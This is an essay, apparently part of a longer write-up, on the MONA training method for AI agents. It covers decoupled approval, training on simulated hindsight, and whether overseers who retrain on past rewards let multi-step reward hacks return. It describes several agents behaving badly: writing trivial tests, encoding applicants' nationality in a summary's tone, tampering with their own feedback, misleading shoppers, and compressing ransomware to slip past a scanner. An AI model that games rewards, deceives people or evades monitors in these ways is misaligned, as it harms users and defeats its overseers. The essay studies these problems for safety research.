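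A rollout also restores only those hacks that the continuation can complete. If the frozen model had ignored tone, a telling summary would have earned no more than a neutral one. But a continuation can complete a hack without doing anything wrong. If an honest but fallible frozen programmer finished the episodes in the programming task, it would never write a program that returns its input unchanged, but it would make mistakes in unusual cases. It would therefore pass ten trivial tests more often than ten thorough ones, and an approval based on its pass rate would reward trivial tests. Nobody has run this version. The published evidence comes from one task, in which the stock model happened to respond to tone from the start.

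### What decoupled approval protects against

Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen rollout as conceptually related to *decoupled approval*, an earlier DeepMind method that also separates what an agent does from what its overseer grades. The two methods make this separation in different places, and decoupling would not have stopped the loan hack.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) considers an agent that can interfere with its own feedback. Suppose one of its actions presses a button that adds 10 to the next grade. The overseer may give that action a low grade, but the agent receives that grade plus 10. Myopic training doesn't help, because the tampering raises the grade for the same step.

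Their remedy is to draw two actions from the policy independently at each step. The agent carries out one of them, a. The overseer grades the other, the *query* k, and training adjusts the probability of k alone. If the agent presses the button, the extra 10 points go to whichever query happened to come up at that moment. Write δ(s, k) for the overseer's true grade and c for the corruption. The expected update is then

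E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The expectation splits because c depends on a, and a is independent of k. The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all possible queries add up to one, so an equal push on every query cancels out. This leaves the update that honest grades would have produced.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks it can push. Ordinary RL tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost no reward. A myopic agent trained on approval, without decoupling, tampered in 18%. It threw the blocks about when its route to the apples passed close to them, but did not set out to create opportunities to tamper. With decoupling, the rate fell to 6%, the same as for an agent trained on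 true rewards that it could not corrupt. Each figure averages only two training runs, but the differences are large. Myopic training and approval together produced most of the drop, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

The guarantee assumes that the overseer's true grades are accurate and that the corruption adds the same amount to the grade for every query. Uesato and colleagues think the second assumption is too strong for many real settings. An action might raise the grades for queries about that same action, for instance by persuading the overseer that such actions are fine.

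The algebra also applies to outcome information, though the paper does not draw this conclusion. Suppose an overseer carelessly lets the current episode's final reward affect her grade for the query. That reward depends on the action the agent took, not on the query. If it shifts her grade by the same amount for every query, it cancels out, as the button's 10 points do. Decoupling therefore protects against an overseer who grades every query more generously because the run went well.

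Decoupling offers no protection against the rollout, because it secures the channel that carries the overseer's judgement but does not correct the judgement. In the rollout, the overseer would give the queried summary itself to the frozen model, and a summary with a telling tone would still earn the higher grade. In the notation above, the hack has moved from c into δ, which the method assumes to be accurate.

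### The case for letting overseers see consequences

Relying on foresight still carries a risk, because an overseer who has to predict consequences can be misled about them, and the agent is often in the best position to mislead her.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of tuning chatbots on people's ratings. People usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends. If a chatbot recommends a television, the rating reflects how good the purchase *sounds*, so training favours making purchases sound good. The chatbot usually ends up exaggerating the good features and leaving out the bad, which *RLHS* calls positive illusion.

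They propose to simulate the consequences before asking for the rating. A language model plays the customer, talks to the chatbot and picks a product or none. A world model, here also a language model, then works out what the customer would discover after the purchase, and the evaluator rates the conversation with that knowledge. The argument for this compares two estimates of the customer's eventual utility U:

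foresight value = E[U], with the state of the world drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U], with the state of the world drawn from a world model that has not seen the conversation

A chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing what the customer believes, but it can affect the hindsight value only through what the customer does afterward. The world model may be wrong about televisions, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort the model.

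In the main test, a simulated shop offers three products at a time, each with a price and eight features that only the chatbot can see. The customer needs one particular feature. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, which is at most 1. When a Llama-2-7B chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility averaged −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was +0.18. True utility was +0.12 when the simulations came from the chatbot's own small model instead of a model ten times its size.

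Language models supplied all the ratings for training. Liang and colleagues then tested two of the resulting chatbots, built on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people, 100 for each chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers told buyers whether the product had what they needed and let them return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
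| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought. In one example, a customer needed 8K resolution, which no television on offer had. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them had it, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did. The hindsight chatbot also did better on tasks outside the shop, averaging 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, against 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

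This is a serious objection to relying on foresight alone. A MONA agent has an incentive to make its current step look promising, and the shop shows how far a chatbot will go when it is judged only on looking promising. The monitored summaries in the loan task gave the MONA agent no comparable opportunity.

### A trade between two kinds of hack

Farquhar and colleagues discuss this work, classifying the misleading sales talk as a single-step hack and accepting that hindsight can reduce it. They object that hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible, and give the frozen rollout as an example. For future systems that outperform people, they expect it to be safer to keep foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided).

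That argument is about which problem will be easier to solve later. No experiment has compared the two policies on the same task. The chatbot in the shop task does nothing after the customer decides, so that task could not have revealed a multi-step hack by the chatbot. The loan task could not have shown the benefit of hindsight, because the outcome it measured was the one its designers did not want maximised.

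The disagreement depends mostly on whether the measured outcome can be trusted. In the shop it can, because nothing the chatbot writes will change whether a television has 8K resolution. The simulated consequences still give the chatbot an incentive to influence what the customer does next, just as the rollout gave the loan agent an incentive to influence the frozen model. But the best way for the chatbot to use that influence is to steer the customer to a suitable and cheap product, which is what the designers hoped for. In the loan task, the same kind of influence helped the agent score well against a biased set of labels.

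Liang and colleagues build this trust into their theory. They prove that, with N steps of hindsight, an estimate of how much better one policy is than another differs from the truth by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards in a step. The bound shrinks fast as N grows, so on this account more hindsight is always better. But r here is the customer's true preference. If the evaluator sees only a measurement that an agent can corrupt, looking further ahead gives the agent more time to corrupt it, and the bound says nothing about that error.

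When a reward is exactly right, ignoring outcomes hurts performance and brings no benefit. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who graded by foresight would have marked it down, so a MONA agent would have been very unlikely to learn it. Winning was exactly what the designers wanted, so they needed no protection from unusual ways of winning. Farquhar and colleagues also did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and patch most hacks.

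The two positions conflict on long tasks, where developers have strong reasons to use hindsight. *HINT-SD* (2026), a method for training agents on tasks with many turns, uses an analyser that reads an episode and attaches corrections to the turns where the agent went wrong. In one example, the analyser traces a failure to a missing Spotify access token at turn 14 and an undefined variable at turn 15. The method consistently outperformed its strongest competitors on two benchmarks.

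Those corrections use own-outcome information, since the analyser knows how the episode ended. Unlike a bare score, though, they can be checked by someone who doesn't know the ending. Anyone who reads turn 14 can confirm that the token is missing, without knowing what happened at turn 30. A designer could therefore show each correction to an overseer who has not seen the ending and train only on those she accepts. No published experiment has tried this filter. In the programming task, an analyser explaining a low pass rate might suggest easier tests, and an overseer who saw only the tests and that suggestion would have good reason to reject it.

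## Approval learned from past episodes and its link to ordinary reinforcement learning

An overseer who grades each step as soon as the agent takes it cannot know how the run will end, but if she has studied enough earlier runs, she knows how such runs usually end. On average, her grades can reflect exactly as much of the later reward as those of an overseer who waits for the result. If she learns perfectly from fresh runs of the current agent, myopic training on her grades moves the agent in the same direction as ordinary RL.

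The argument for this combines textbook results about RL with two theorems in the MONA paper, but its conclusion is not itself a published theorem.

### Why the outcome of one run adds only noise

A policy-gradient update multiplies a score for the step by ∇ log π(a_i | s_i), and in ordinary RL that score is the discounted total of rewards from step i onwards. This total is the *return*, written G(i). It differs from run to run even when the agent takes the same action in the same state, because chance events differ and so do the agent's later choices. Its average over all those continuations is the *action value*:

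Q(s, a) = E[G(i) | s_i = s, a_i = a]

The average assumes that the agent follows its current policy after step i. Any particular return is then Q(s_i, a_i) plus a remainder, which is the luck of that run. By the definition of Q, the luck averages zero for every state and action. The direction ∇ log π(a_i | s_i) depends only on the state and the action, so the luck still averages zero after multiplication by it. Therefore

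E[G(i) · ∇ log π(a_i | s_i)] = E[Q(s_i, a_i) · ∇ log π(a_i | s_i)]

The *policy gradient theorem*, a standard result, says that both sides give the direction that raises expected total reward fastest.

Suppose an action leads to a return of 2 in one run out of twenty and 0.8 in the rest. An overseer who waits for each result grades the action 2 once and 0.8 nineteen times, while one who has learned the average return grades it 0.86 every time. Both give a total of 17.2 over the twenty runs, so waiting only adds noise, and the agent would probably learn faster from the overseer who uses the average.

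The overseer can learn the average by training a model on finished episodes to predict the return from the state and the action. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean return for that state and action, which is Q. *AutoPSV* (2024), which presents a method for training models to check reasoning step by step, states a version of this as a theorem. Its model is trained only on whether whole solutions reached the right answer, but its score for a partial solution estimates the probability that the solution will end correctly. The method then uses drops in that score to find the first wrong step.

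In MONA's notation, the overseer's approval would be r_A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − r_I(s, a), which is the later reward she expects. Adding the immediate reward r_I gives Q. Filan made the same point to Lindner in passing, saying that MONA is just ordinary RL if the approval is the Q-function of the actual reward.

### The overseer as a critic

RL already has a name for a component that does this overseer's job. In *actor-critic* methods, one model (the actor) chooses actions, while another (the critic) learns from experience to predict returns. Training reinforces the actor's choices according to the critic's predictions. A common version scores a step by

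r(i) + γ·V(s_(i+1)) − V(s_i)

where V(s), the *state value*, is the return the agent can expect from state s. The last term is the same whatever the agent does in s_i, so it serves only as a baseline. What remains is the immediate reward plus a prediction, learned from experience, of what the next state is worth. MONA's r_I + r_A has the same form, and MONA lets the approval depend on the state that the action directly brings about. An overseer who keeps retraining on the measured results of the agent's recent episodes is therefore a critic, whether she is a person or a neural network.

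Farquhar and colleagues prove two theorems about approvals of this form. Both set the approval for an action to the expected value of the next state under some policy μ:

r_A(s_i, a) = E[V_μ(s_(i+1))]

Theorem C.3 states that if μ is an optimal policy, meaning one with the highest possible expected total reward, then MONA also produces an optimal policy. The proof is short because choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and optimal next-state value is the textbook condition for optimal behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues present the theorem as evidence that MONA can in principle find the best policy for any task if the approvals are good enough.

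The theorem defines "optimal" by the task's reward function. In the programming task, that is the observed reward, which an agent can maximise by writing trivial tests and a program that passes them. Approval that is "ideal" in the theorem's sense would therefore lead the agent back to the full hack. The theorem supports MONA's usefulness only if the reward is correct, and MONA is meant for cases where it may not be.

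Theorem C.4 allows μ to be any expert's policy, optimal or not. The MONA agent then earns at least as much expected reward as the expert from every state. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as one step of improvement over the expert, compared with none for an agent that only imitates. Each of the agent's actions is the best one assuming the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert would never complete a hack, an action that earns reward only when somebody completes the hack will get a low value.

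Filan suggested an experiment to test how much this single improvement can achieve. It would train a Go program myopically, using a strong amateur's value function for the approvals, and measure how much better than the amateur the program became. Lindner thought this was a great proposal.

If the expert is last month's version of the agent, then by Theorem C.4 this month's agent will do at least as well as last month's. After the overseer is retrained on this month's episodes, the theorem applies again from the new starting point. This alternation between measuring the current policy's values and using them to improve the policy is *policy iteration*. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, exact policy iteration ends at an optimal policy. The expert's habits had kept the agent away from the hack, but an overseer trained on the agent's own episodes learns from the agent's habits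 instead.

### A hack learned without foresight

An invented task with two routes shows how this happens. On the normal route, which the designers want, the agent does the work honestly and gets a reward of 1. On the other route, it first takes a preparatory step that gives no reward. It can then finish a hack for a reward of 2, or do the work honestly from a worse position for a reward of 0.8. Rewards are not discounted.

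Let h be the probability that the agent finishes the hack once it is in the prepared state. The preparatory step is then worth

2·h + 0.8·(1 − h) = 0.8 + 1.2·h

This beats the normal route when h is greater than 1/6.

At first the agent rarely finds the hack (h = 0.05). The overseer has read many logs, so she values the preparatory step at 0.86 and the normal route at 1. Myopic training on these grades makes preparation less common, as the designers hope.

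The agent still prepares occasionally because it picks its actions at random from a distribution. When it does, it reaches step two, where finishing the hack earns an immediate 2 and honest work an immediate 0.8. Because these rewards are immediate, myopic training makes finishing more likely. As h rises, recent episodes show better results after preparation. An overseer who retrains on them raises her grade accordingly, as in this invented sequence:

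| h when the overseer retrains | Grade for preparing | Grade for the normal route | What training reinforces at step one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 1 | The normal route |
| 0.12 | 0.94 | 1 | The normal route |
| 0.30 | 1.16 | 1 | Preparing |
| 0.95 | 1.94 | 1 | Preparing |

By the end, the agent prepares and finishes the hack in almost every run. No run's grade depends on its own outcome, and neither the agent nor the overseer has to foresee the hack. Ordinary RL has the same threshold of one sixth because the threshold depends only on the rewards. Waiting for the overseer to retrain delays the hack but does not prevent it.

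However, the agent may learn to finish the hack before it learns not to prepare. For example, a simple policy might have one adjustable parameter for each step, equal learning rates, and updates that match their averages. If the agent starts out preparing half the time and the first overseer's grades stay in force, h passes one sixth while the agent still prepares in some runs. If the overseer retrains any time after that, her new grades will favour preparation.

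If the overseer never retrains, her grade for preparing stays at 0.86 and the agent gradually stops preparing. The agent would eventually be quite likely to finish the hack if someone placed it in the prepared state, but it has learned not to enter that state. The same initial grades and myopic training thus lead to opposite results, depending on whether the overseer keeps learning.

If exploration never reaches the prepared state, h stays at 0.05 and the overseer learns nothing about that state from new logs. This happens from the start if the agent always takes the higher-graded action. Ordinary RL would miss the hack for the same reason, so this kind of safety doesn't come from MONA.

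Longer hacks take more rounds of retraining to learn. Suppose a hack needs five moves and the original agent almost never makes the later ones. Myopic training teaches the last move first, because it earns an immediate reward. After one round of retraining, the overseer values the state just before the last move, and the agent learns the fourth move. Further rounds teach the earlier moves in reverse order. As a rough rule, each round extends the agent's effective foresight by at least one step.

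Farquhar and colleagues treat MONA and ordinary RL as two ends of a range, set by the number of steps over which training optimises. In their box-pushing grid, a camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. Agents trained with longer horizons learned to block the camera with one box, then push both boxes in and score twice. Repeatedly retraining approval on observed results could also move training towards ordinary RL, even while the official horizon stays at one step.

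It might even do so more smoothly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, so a longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In exact policy iteration, however, each round earns at least as much as the last.

### What the equivalence depends on

The overseer in this derivation learns from observed reward. Suppose her logs instead contain the designers' own scores, with 0 for a finished hack. Preparation is then worth 0.8·(1 − h), which falls from 0.76 towards zero as the agent gets better at finishing the hack, so retraining makes the overseer stricter. But designers who could recognise every finished hack would have little need for MONA. Whether an overseer can learn selectively from imperfect results is a separate problem.

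The overseer also learns from the current agent. If her data are a month old, she grades as if the agent still had last month's habits, which delays the hack. If the data come from a different agent or from people, and never change, Theorem C.4 still applies, and she supplies one step of improvement over whoever produced them. This limits the improvement but does not always make it safe. Honest but fallible programmers would pass ten trivial tests more often than ten thorough ones, so an overseer who had learned only from their pass rates would still favour trivial tests.

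The overseer's estimates also depend on the amount of data, and a small log can make them too low or too high. If an agent prepares in a tenth of its runs and finishes the hack in a twentieth of those, 1,000 logged runs contain about 100 preparations and 5 finished hacks, which is enough to estimate the value of preparing at about 0.86. A log with only ten preparations has about a 60% chance of containing no finished hack, in which case the overseer would value preparing at 0.8. It also has about a 9% chance of containing two or more, which would put her estimate above 1 and lead her to approve of preparation before the agent could do the hack reliably.

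The derivation assumes an unrestricted learner, who can fit any pattern in the data and sees everything the agent sees. If she cannot distinguish the preparatory step from normal work, she will give both the same average grade, and training will not favour either. Other restrictions could distort her grades in either direction. A human overseer may also refuse to approve of a step if the only reason to do so is that it has been associated with good results.

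### How much a total score reveals about each step

Logs often record only how a whole run went. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that an overseer can still learn a surprising amount about individual steps from such records.

They consider a learner that has a set of past episodes, each with its total reward but no rewards for single steps. The learner searches a set of candidate reward models for the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals, measured by squared error. Jia and colleagues then ask how well this model predicts the expected total reward of a *different* policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, their Theorem 1 bounds the error by a constant times

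H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R| / δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, n is the number of episodes, and |R| is the number of candidate models, one of which must be correct. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy visits them and how often the policy that produced the data did.

The learned step rewards don't have to match the true ones, but they have to add up correctly along the routes that the data cover. A model could overrate an early step and underrate a later one by the same amount, so that the errors cancel in the recorded totals but not under a new policy. The proof addresses this by using the fact that many different histories pass through the same state and go on to many different futures. If the errors before or after a commonly visited state varied much, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the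 model would fit the recorded totals poorly.

The gain can be large. Suppose an episode has 20 independent yes-or-no choices, and the old policy chose at random while the new policy always makes one particular sequence of choices. (These numbers are illustrative and not from the paper.) That sequence would appear in only about one in a million old episodes, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. But the old policy made each of the 20 choices half the time, so C is only 2. An overseer could therefore learn the value of a sequence that never appeared in her logs, as long as they contained the individual choices.

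Jia and colleagues also point out that much of this advantage disappears when the state is the entire text so far, as it often is for a language model. The last state then contains the whole trajectory, so covering the states means covering the trajectories. An overseer who grades a language agent on its full history will need either far more episodes or a good way to recognise when two different histories amount to the same situation.

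The paper is about how efficiently systems can learn from data, and it assumes the reward is correct. If the reward is hackable, the same mathematics suggests that recording only total scores will not stop a capable learner from working out which early steps lead to hacks.

A further result shows how much protection myopia still gives when step scores come from outcomes. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. In Theorem 6, Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards. A policy that maximises the sum of these advantages over the whole episode also maximises the original total reward.

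Suppose the overseer in the invented task never retrains and believes that h is 0.05. Let V₀ be her estimate of what the agent usually earns from the start. She scores preparing at 0.86 − V₀ and, once the agent has prepared, finishing the hack at 2 − 0.86. These add up to 2 − V₀, while the normal route scores 1 − V₀, so ordinary RL on her step scores would learn the hack even though her scores never change. Myopic training compares only the scores at step one, 0.86 − V₀ and 1 − V₀, so the agent takes the normal route. Myopia therefore still protects against the hack when approvals come from old outcomes, but not when the overseer keeps them up to date.

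Jia and colleagues warn that using Q as the step reward, instead of the advantage, can produce a bad policy. The warning applies when training adds up these rewards over an episode. Under myopic training the choice makes no difference, because Q and the advantage differ by V(s), which is the same for every action in a given state.

### Ngo's argument against myopic training

In 2020, before MONA existed, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Arguments against myopic training* that the approach has major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. Farquhar and colleagues cite him as questioning the value of myopic optimisation.

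Ngo argues that for a myopic agent to be useful, the approval must itself be an estimate of how much an action contributes to results many steps away. He considers this difficult because the supervisor (his word for the overseer) has to know in advance how good an action is, whereas in ordinary RL she only has to recognise a good result. For example, when an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply and base the reward on it.

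Ngo then supposes that she succeeds perfectly, so that the approval equals the optimal action value for some reward. An agent that plans how to reach high-reward states will do well under ordinary training on that reward. It will also do well under myopic training on the approvals, because planning is a good way to find the highest-value action. So Ngo sees no reason for the myopic agent to think less about the long term.

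Nor does he think that the match is limited to special cases. Any approval function M(s, a) is the optimal action value for the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state. A far-sighted agent trained on R receives M(s, a), loses the best approval available next, and then collects that same amount by acting well from s′. What it gains overall is M(s, a). Every myopic set-up therefore has a non-myopic twin with the same best policy.

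In the invented task, preparing gets an approval of 0.86 under the first overseer, and the best score at step two is 2. Ngo's formula gives the preparatory step a reward of 0.86 − 2 = −1.14. This MONA agent is therefore equivalent to a non-myopic agent that receives a penalty of 1.14 for preparing, which ordinary RL on the observed reward would not impose. The general formula for the penalty is 1.2·(1 − h). The penalty shrinks as the overseer learns from a more practised agent, and it reaches zero when the agent always finishes the hack. The equivalent non-myopic agent is then trained by ordinary RL. So MONA can be safer despite the equivalence, as long as the overseer's approvals differ from the agent's real action values for the relevant actions.

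Ngo expects those differences to disappear in any competitive agent. In his example, a myopic agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest, reads the propaganda in her own prediction, is swayed by it, and rewards the opening. Ngo argues that if she couldn't predict in that much detail, she also couldn't reward other plans that depend on details, such as making the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before anyone assembles it, and so couldn't train a competitive agent.

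That last premise is open to doubt for an overseer who forecasts by imagining what will happen, since she may judge a plan well without picturing every detail. It is harder to doubt for one who learns from past results. She does not need to imagine the propaganda at all. If novels with such openings have sold well, she can give the opening a high grade without knowing what came later in them. (Ngo does not discuss this case.)

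Ngo allows one exception to the equivalence. If an agent can interfere with its own feedback, ordinary training teaches it to look for chances to do so, while myopic training largely doesn't. Ngo thought agents were unlikely to discover such tampering by chance, but agents in Uesato and colleagues' apple-collecting world discovered it easily. Myopic approval training made tampering much rarer there.

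### The replies

Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the MONA paper, answered Ngo in the comments. He conceded that approval is a handicap when a correct reward is available, that perfect approvals can be turned into a perfect reward, and that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically. But he argued that small mistakes in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour worthwhile, whereas small mistakes in approval probably won't. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing, which a person approving each action would not have approved of.

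Ngo replied that a small mistake in the *process* that produces approvals can affect all of them. If a supervisor approves of whatever she expects to bring in more berries, she will approve of gaining power wherever power brings in berries. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove when she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo responded that a supervisor giving ordinary rewards could also penalise this if she noticed it.

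Another commenter doubted that many separate approval judgements would happen to combine into a dangerous plan. Ngo thought they would, because the supervisor bases all of them on the same forecast of the outcome. A further comment proposed that the key issue in myopic training is whether errors stay small, because independent mistakes in separate judgements do little harm, but a mistake that spreads from one judgement to others can do a lot.

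By that standard, learning approvals from observed results is a bad sign. In the invented task, the reward function mistakenly gives a finished hack 2. This one error directly raises the score for finishing the hack and, through the logs, raises the grade for preparing it. The two judgements agree because they share this source. Shah's boat example assumes an overseer who looks at the circling boat and finds it absurd, but an overseer who had learned only from recorded points would have approved of it.

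Shah and Ngo largely agreed on where they differed. Shah thought people can often approve or disapprove of an action without estimating its consequences, and that methods for strengthening the overseer could keep her more capable than the agent. Ngo expected any approval good enough for a competitive agent to amount to estimating consequences. Evan Hubinger, another researcher, raised the case of a model trained to reproduce what its overseer would do. This avoids the dispute because nobody grades the model's actions by their consequences. Ngo accepted that the argument didn't apply to such a model but doubted this kind of training could compete with other methods.

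Five years later, Filan asked Lindner about the example of the novel. Lindner agreed that a policy that carries out a multi-step hack could be optimal under myopic training, but he doubted that training would find it. He said Ngo's argument starts with a model that already plans far ahead and is trying to deceive its overseer, while MONA changes the local incentives that determine what a model learns in training. An early step towards a hack usually looks odd or useless to the overseer, so training doesn't reinforce it.

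Filan was less sure that local incentives were safe. Lindner conceded that approval might happen to favour a step that sets up a hack, but said the agent would then take the step for the approval, not the hack. Filan replied that the overseer might have approved of the step *because* it set up the hack.

Lindner's answer is strongest for an overseer whose standards stay fixed. In the invented task, a fixed overseer keeps the agent on the normal route, even after the agent has become good at finishing the hack. But if the overseer retrains on observed rewards, the incentives at each step are enough to produce the hack. At step two the agent learns to take the larger immediate reward, and at step one it learns to take the action with the higher grade. It never has to plan ahead or deceive anyone, because the overseer's updated grades already include the value of what the agent will do next.

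## Which lessons from past results an overseer can use safely

Training gradually turns back into ordinary RL if the overseer keeps retraining on observed reward, but an overseer who never learns from any result may approve steps that achieve nothing useful. Designers who want something in between have to decide which results she may learn from and in what form. The MONA experiments do not compare these choices, so the case for each rests on argument. The numerical examples below are invented.

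### Why an overseer should learn at all

In a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked what MONA would look like for an agent that operates a computer. He pictured a trillion small actions, with three AI models using about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to debate each one. One model would argue for the action, one would argue against it and one would judge. Nobody would look at what the action achieved. He worried that this training would produce actions that look good to the judges but don't accomplish anything.

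Shah replied that he saw no reason to expect an agent this weak to fool its judges, and that honest mistakes would be easy to recover from. Suppose the agent is booking a restaurant table and an inattentive overseer approves a click on "Menu". She can see the history of the run, so she should next approve of going back, and she is unlikely to make the same mistake right away. The agent is slow and sometimes clicks the wrong link, but it books the table. He also suggested larger steps of perhaps a hundred clicks each.

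This answer works when a bad step soon shows up in the history. Writing ten trivial tests is a bad step that doesn't show up, because the program passes them and the run ends. An overseer who has never seen thin tests miss a bug could approve of them in every episode unless somebody tells her about the bugs.

Byrnes's doubts go further. In one of his examples, an AI system is designing an aeroplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. That may be the right question, but the system is rewarded only for a good audit, not for advancing the project, so the auditor must be able to pick this proposal out of a thousand or a million similar ones. Byrnes thought the auditor could hardly do that without redoing much of the project.

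Past results would address only part of his objection. The auditor could learn from records of earlier aircraft projects that questions about materials often prevent expensive redesigns, but not whether the bolts in *this* aeroplane are still an open question. In another of his examples, the system asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard on the grounds that it is unsure of a rule, and the auditor cannot tell whether it really is. She could learn the average value of buying standards from old records, but that doesn't help if the system already knows the answer.

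Some evidence suggests that an overseer can be useful without learning from the agent's results. A commenter asked whether a MONA agent would copy what its overseer would have done, produce impressive but useless steps, or find useful steps that the overseer would have missed. One of the researchers replied that the agent's true performance rose during training in both the programming task and the loan task, which suggested that it was finding useful steps. The researcher acknowledged that some of the feedback came from real results, such as whether the code passed its tests.

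Those tasks also required little of the overseer. When Filan asked why the loan summaries were useful although nothing rewarded useful summaries, Lindner replied that an application contained only about five to ten relevant facts. The summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat them all. An ignorant overseer does little harm when the agent's first step is good by default. On harder tasks she may do more harm, and learning from past results may not prevent it. In the box-pushing grid, the best learned overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* prevented hacking but seldom got the agent to complete the task.

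Human expertise comes from past results. Lindner told Filan that he finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one, and that he often recognises a student's idea as excellent when he would never have had it himself. He expects this gap to let people train agents that do research better than they do. Researchers presumably learn to judge proposals by seeing how earlier projects turned out, so banning all knowledge of results would rule out the best overseers.

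But a researcher's experience is quite different from a log of scores. He usually finds out how a project succeeded as well as whether it did, and he hears from critics and from people who tried to build on the work. His students generally haven't spent thousands of rounds adjusting their proposals to whatever he praised. So the argument from expertise shows that an overseer may learn from some results, but not that those results include an agent's rewards.

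Another argument for learning from past results is that a lesson the overseer understands keeps the agent within strategies she understands. Farquhar and colleagues compare the behaviour people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight, which MONA is supposed to give the agent no incentive to leave. On this view, an overseer who learns something new widens the spotlight. But she can understand a lesson without understanding why it holds. "Programs pass more often when the tests are short and alike" is easy to understand and true of the hacking agent's logs, but an overseer who acts on it will reward the hack.

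### A lesson in words and a score fitted to results

An overseer might draw a general lesson from a month of episodes, such as "tests with only empty inputs miss bugs." This lesson links a fault to its effect. Anyone who doubts it can check it without the logs by running a few broken programs on an empty list and seeing how many pass.

A fitted score is the output of a model trained to predict reward from a step. It raises approval for whatever preceded high reward, without a reason anyone could check.

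In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent, trained to make money by operating a computer, that discovers ransomware. The overseer didn't foresee this, but a scanner that checks outgoing code catches it. Ordinary RL against the scanner might teach the agent to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent would not learn this, because compressing the code wouldn't look any better to the overseer, even if she had never thought about compression.

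If that overseer now uses a score fitted to last quarter's profits, and runs with compressed files made more money, the score will favour compression. Not having thought about compression will no longer protect her from rewarding it. A prediction market has the same problem when it correctly forecasts a high reward without revealing how the agent will earn it.

Fitted scores can also be wrong about causes. If the agent writes thorough tests mainly for hard problems, the logs will contain thorough tests followed by failure, and a score that doesn't account for the difficulty of the problems will penalize thorough tests. A person who knows why thorough tests help is less likely to make that mistake.

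In the loan task, stating lessons in general terms would have blocked the hack. The tone of a summary conveys nationality only if it differs between Welsh and English applicants. A lesson such as "warm summaries lead to better decisions" doesn't mention nationality, so an agent that followed it would write warm summaries for everyone, and the tone would convey nothing. Only a lesson that called for warm summaries for Welsh applicants and cool ones for English applicants would reward the hack, and nobody would endorse that once it was written down. A fitted score that took both the application and the summary as inputs could learn the same rule without anyone stating it.

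General lessons also have a weakness, because an agent can satisfy their wording without serving their purpose. The hacking agent in the programming task tested its sorting program on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. This test is as useless as one with an empty input, but an overseer who applies only the wording of the lesson about empty inputs will let it through. An overseer will object to the sorted list too if they understand that empty inputs miss bugs because a program that does no sorting can pass them.

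### Knowing what the agent can do

Some lessons about the agent itself are harmless. Suppose it can fix a program either by patching one function, which gives a correct result 60% of the time, or by rewriting the whole module. A finished rewrite is correct 90% of the time and an unfinished one 20%. If q is the chance that the agent finishes, a rewrite is worth

0.9·q + 0.2·(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7·q

which beats patching once q exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. Last spring's agent finished 40% of its rewrites, so the overseer rightly discouraged them, at a value of 0.48 against 0.60. This autumn's agent finishes 80%, which makes a rewrite worth 0.76. An overseer who has read the recent logs will now approve of rewrites, and she should.

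The overseer's approval has policy-level dependence, but this seems harmless. She has to predict how useful an action will be, and she can't do that well without some idea of what the agent can carry out.

The arithmetic is the same as in the invented task with a preparatory step, where preparing became more valuable as the agent got better at finishing the hack. A test for policy-level dependence therefore gives the same result in both cases. The cases differ in what the agent does later, because the overseer would be content to watch it finish a rewrite but not a hack.

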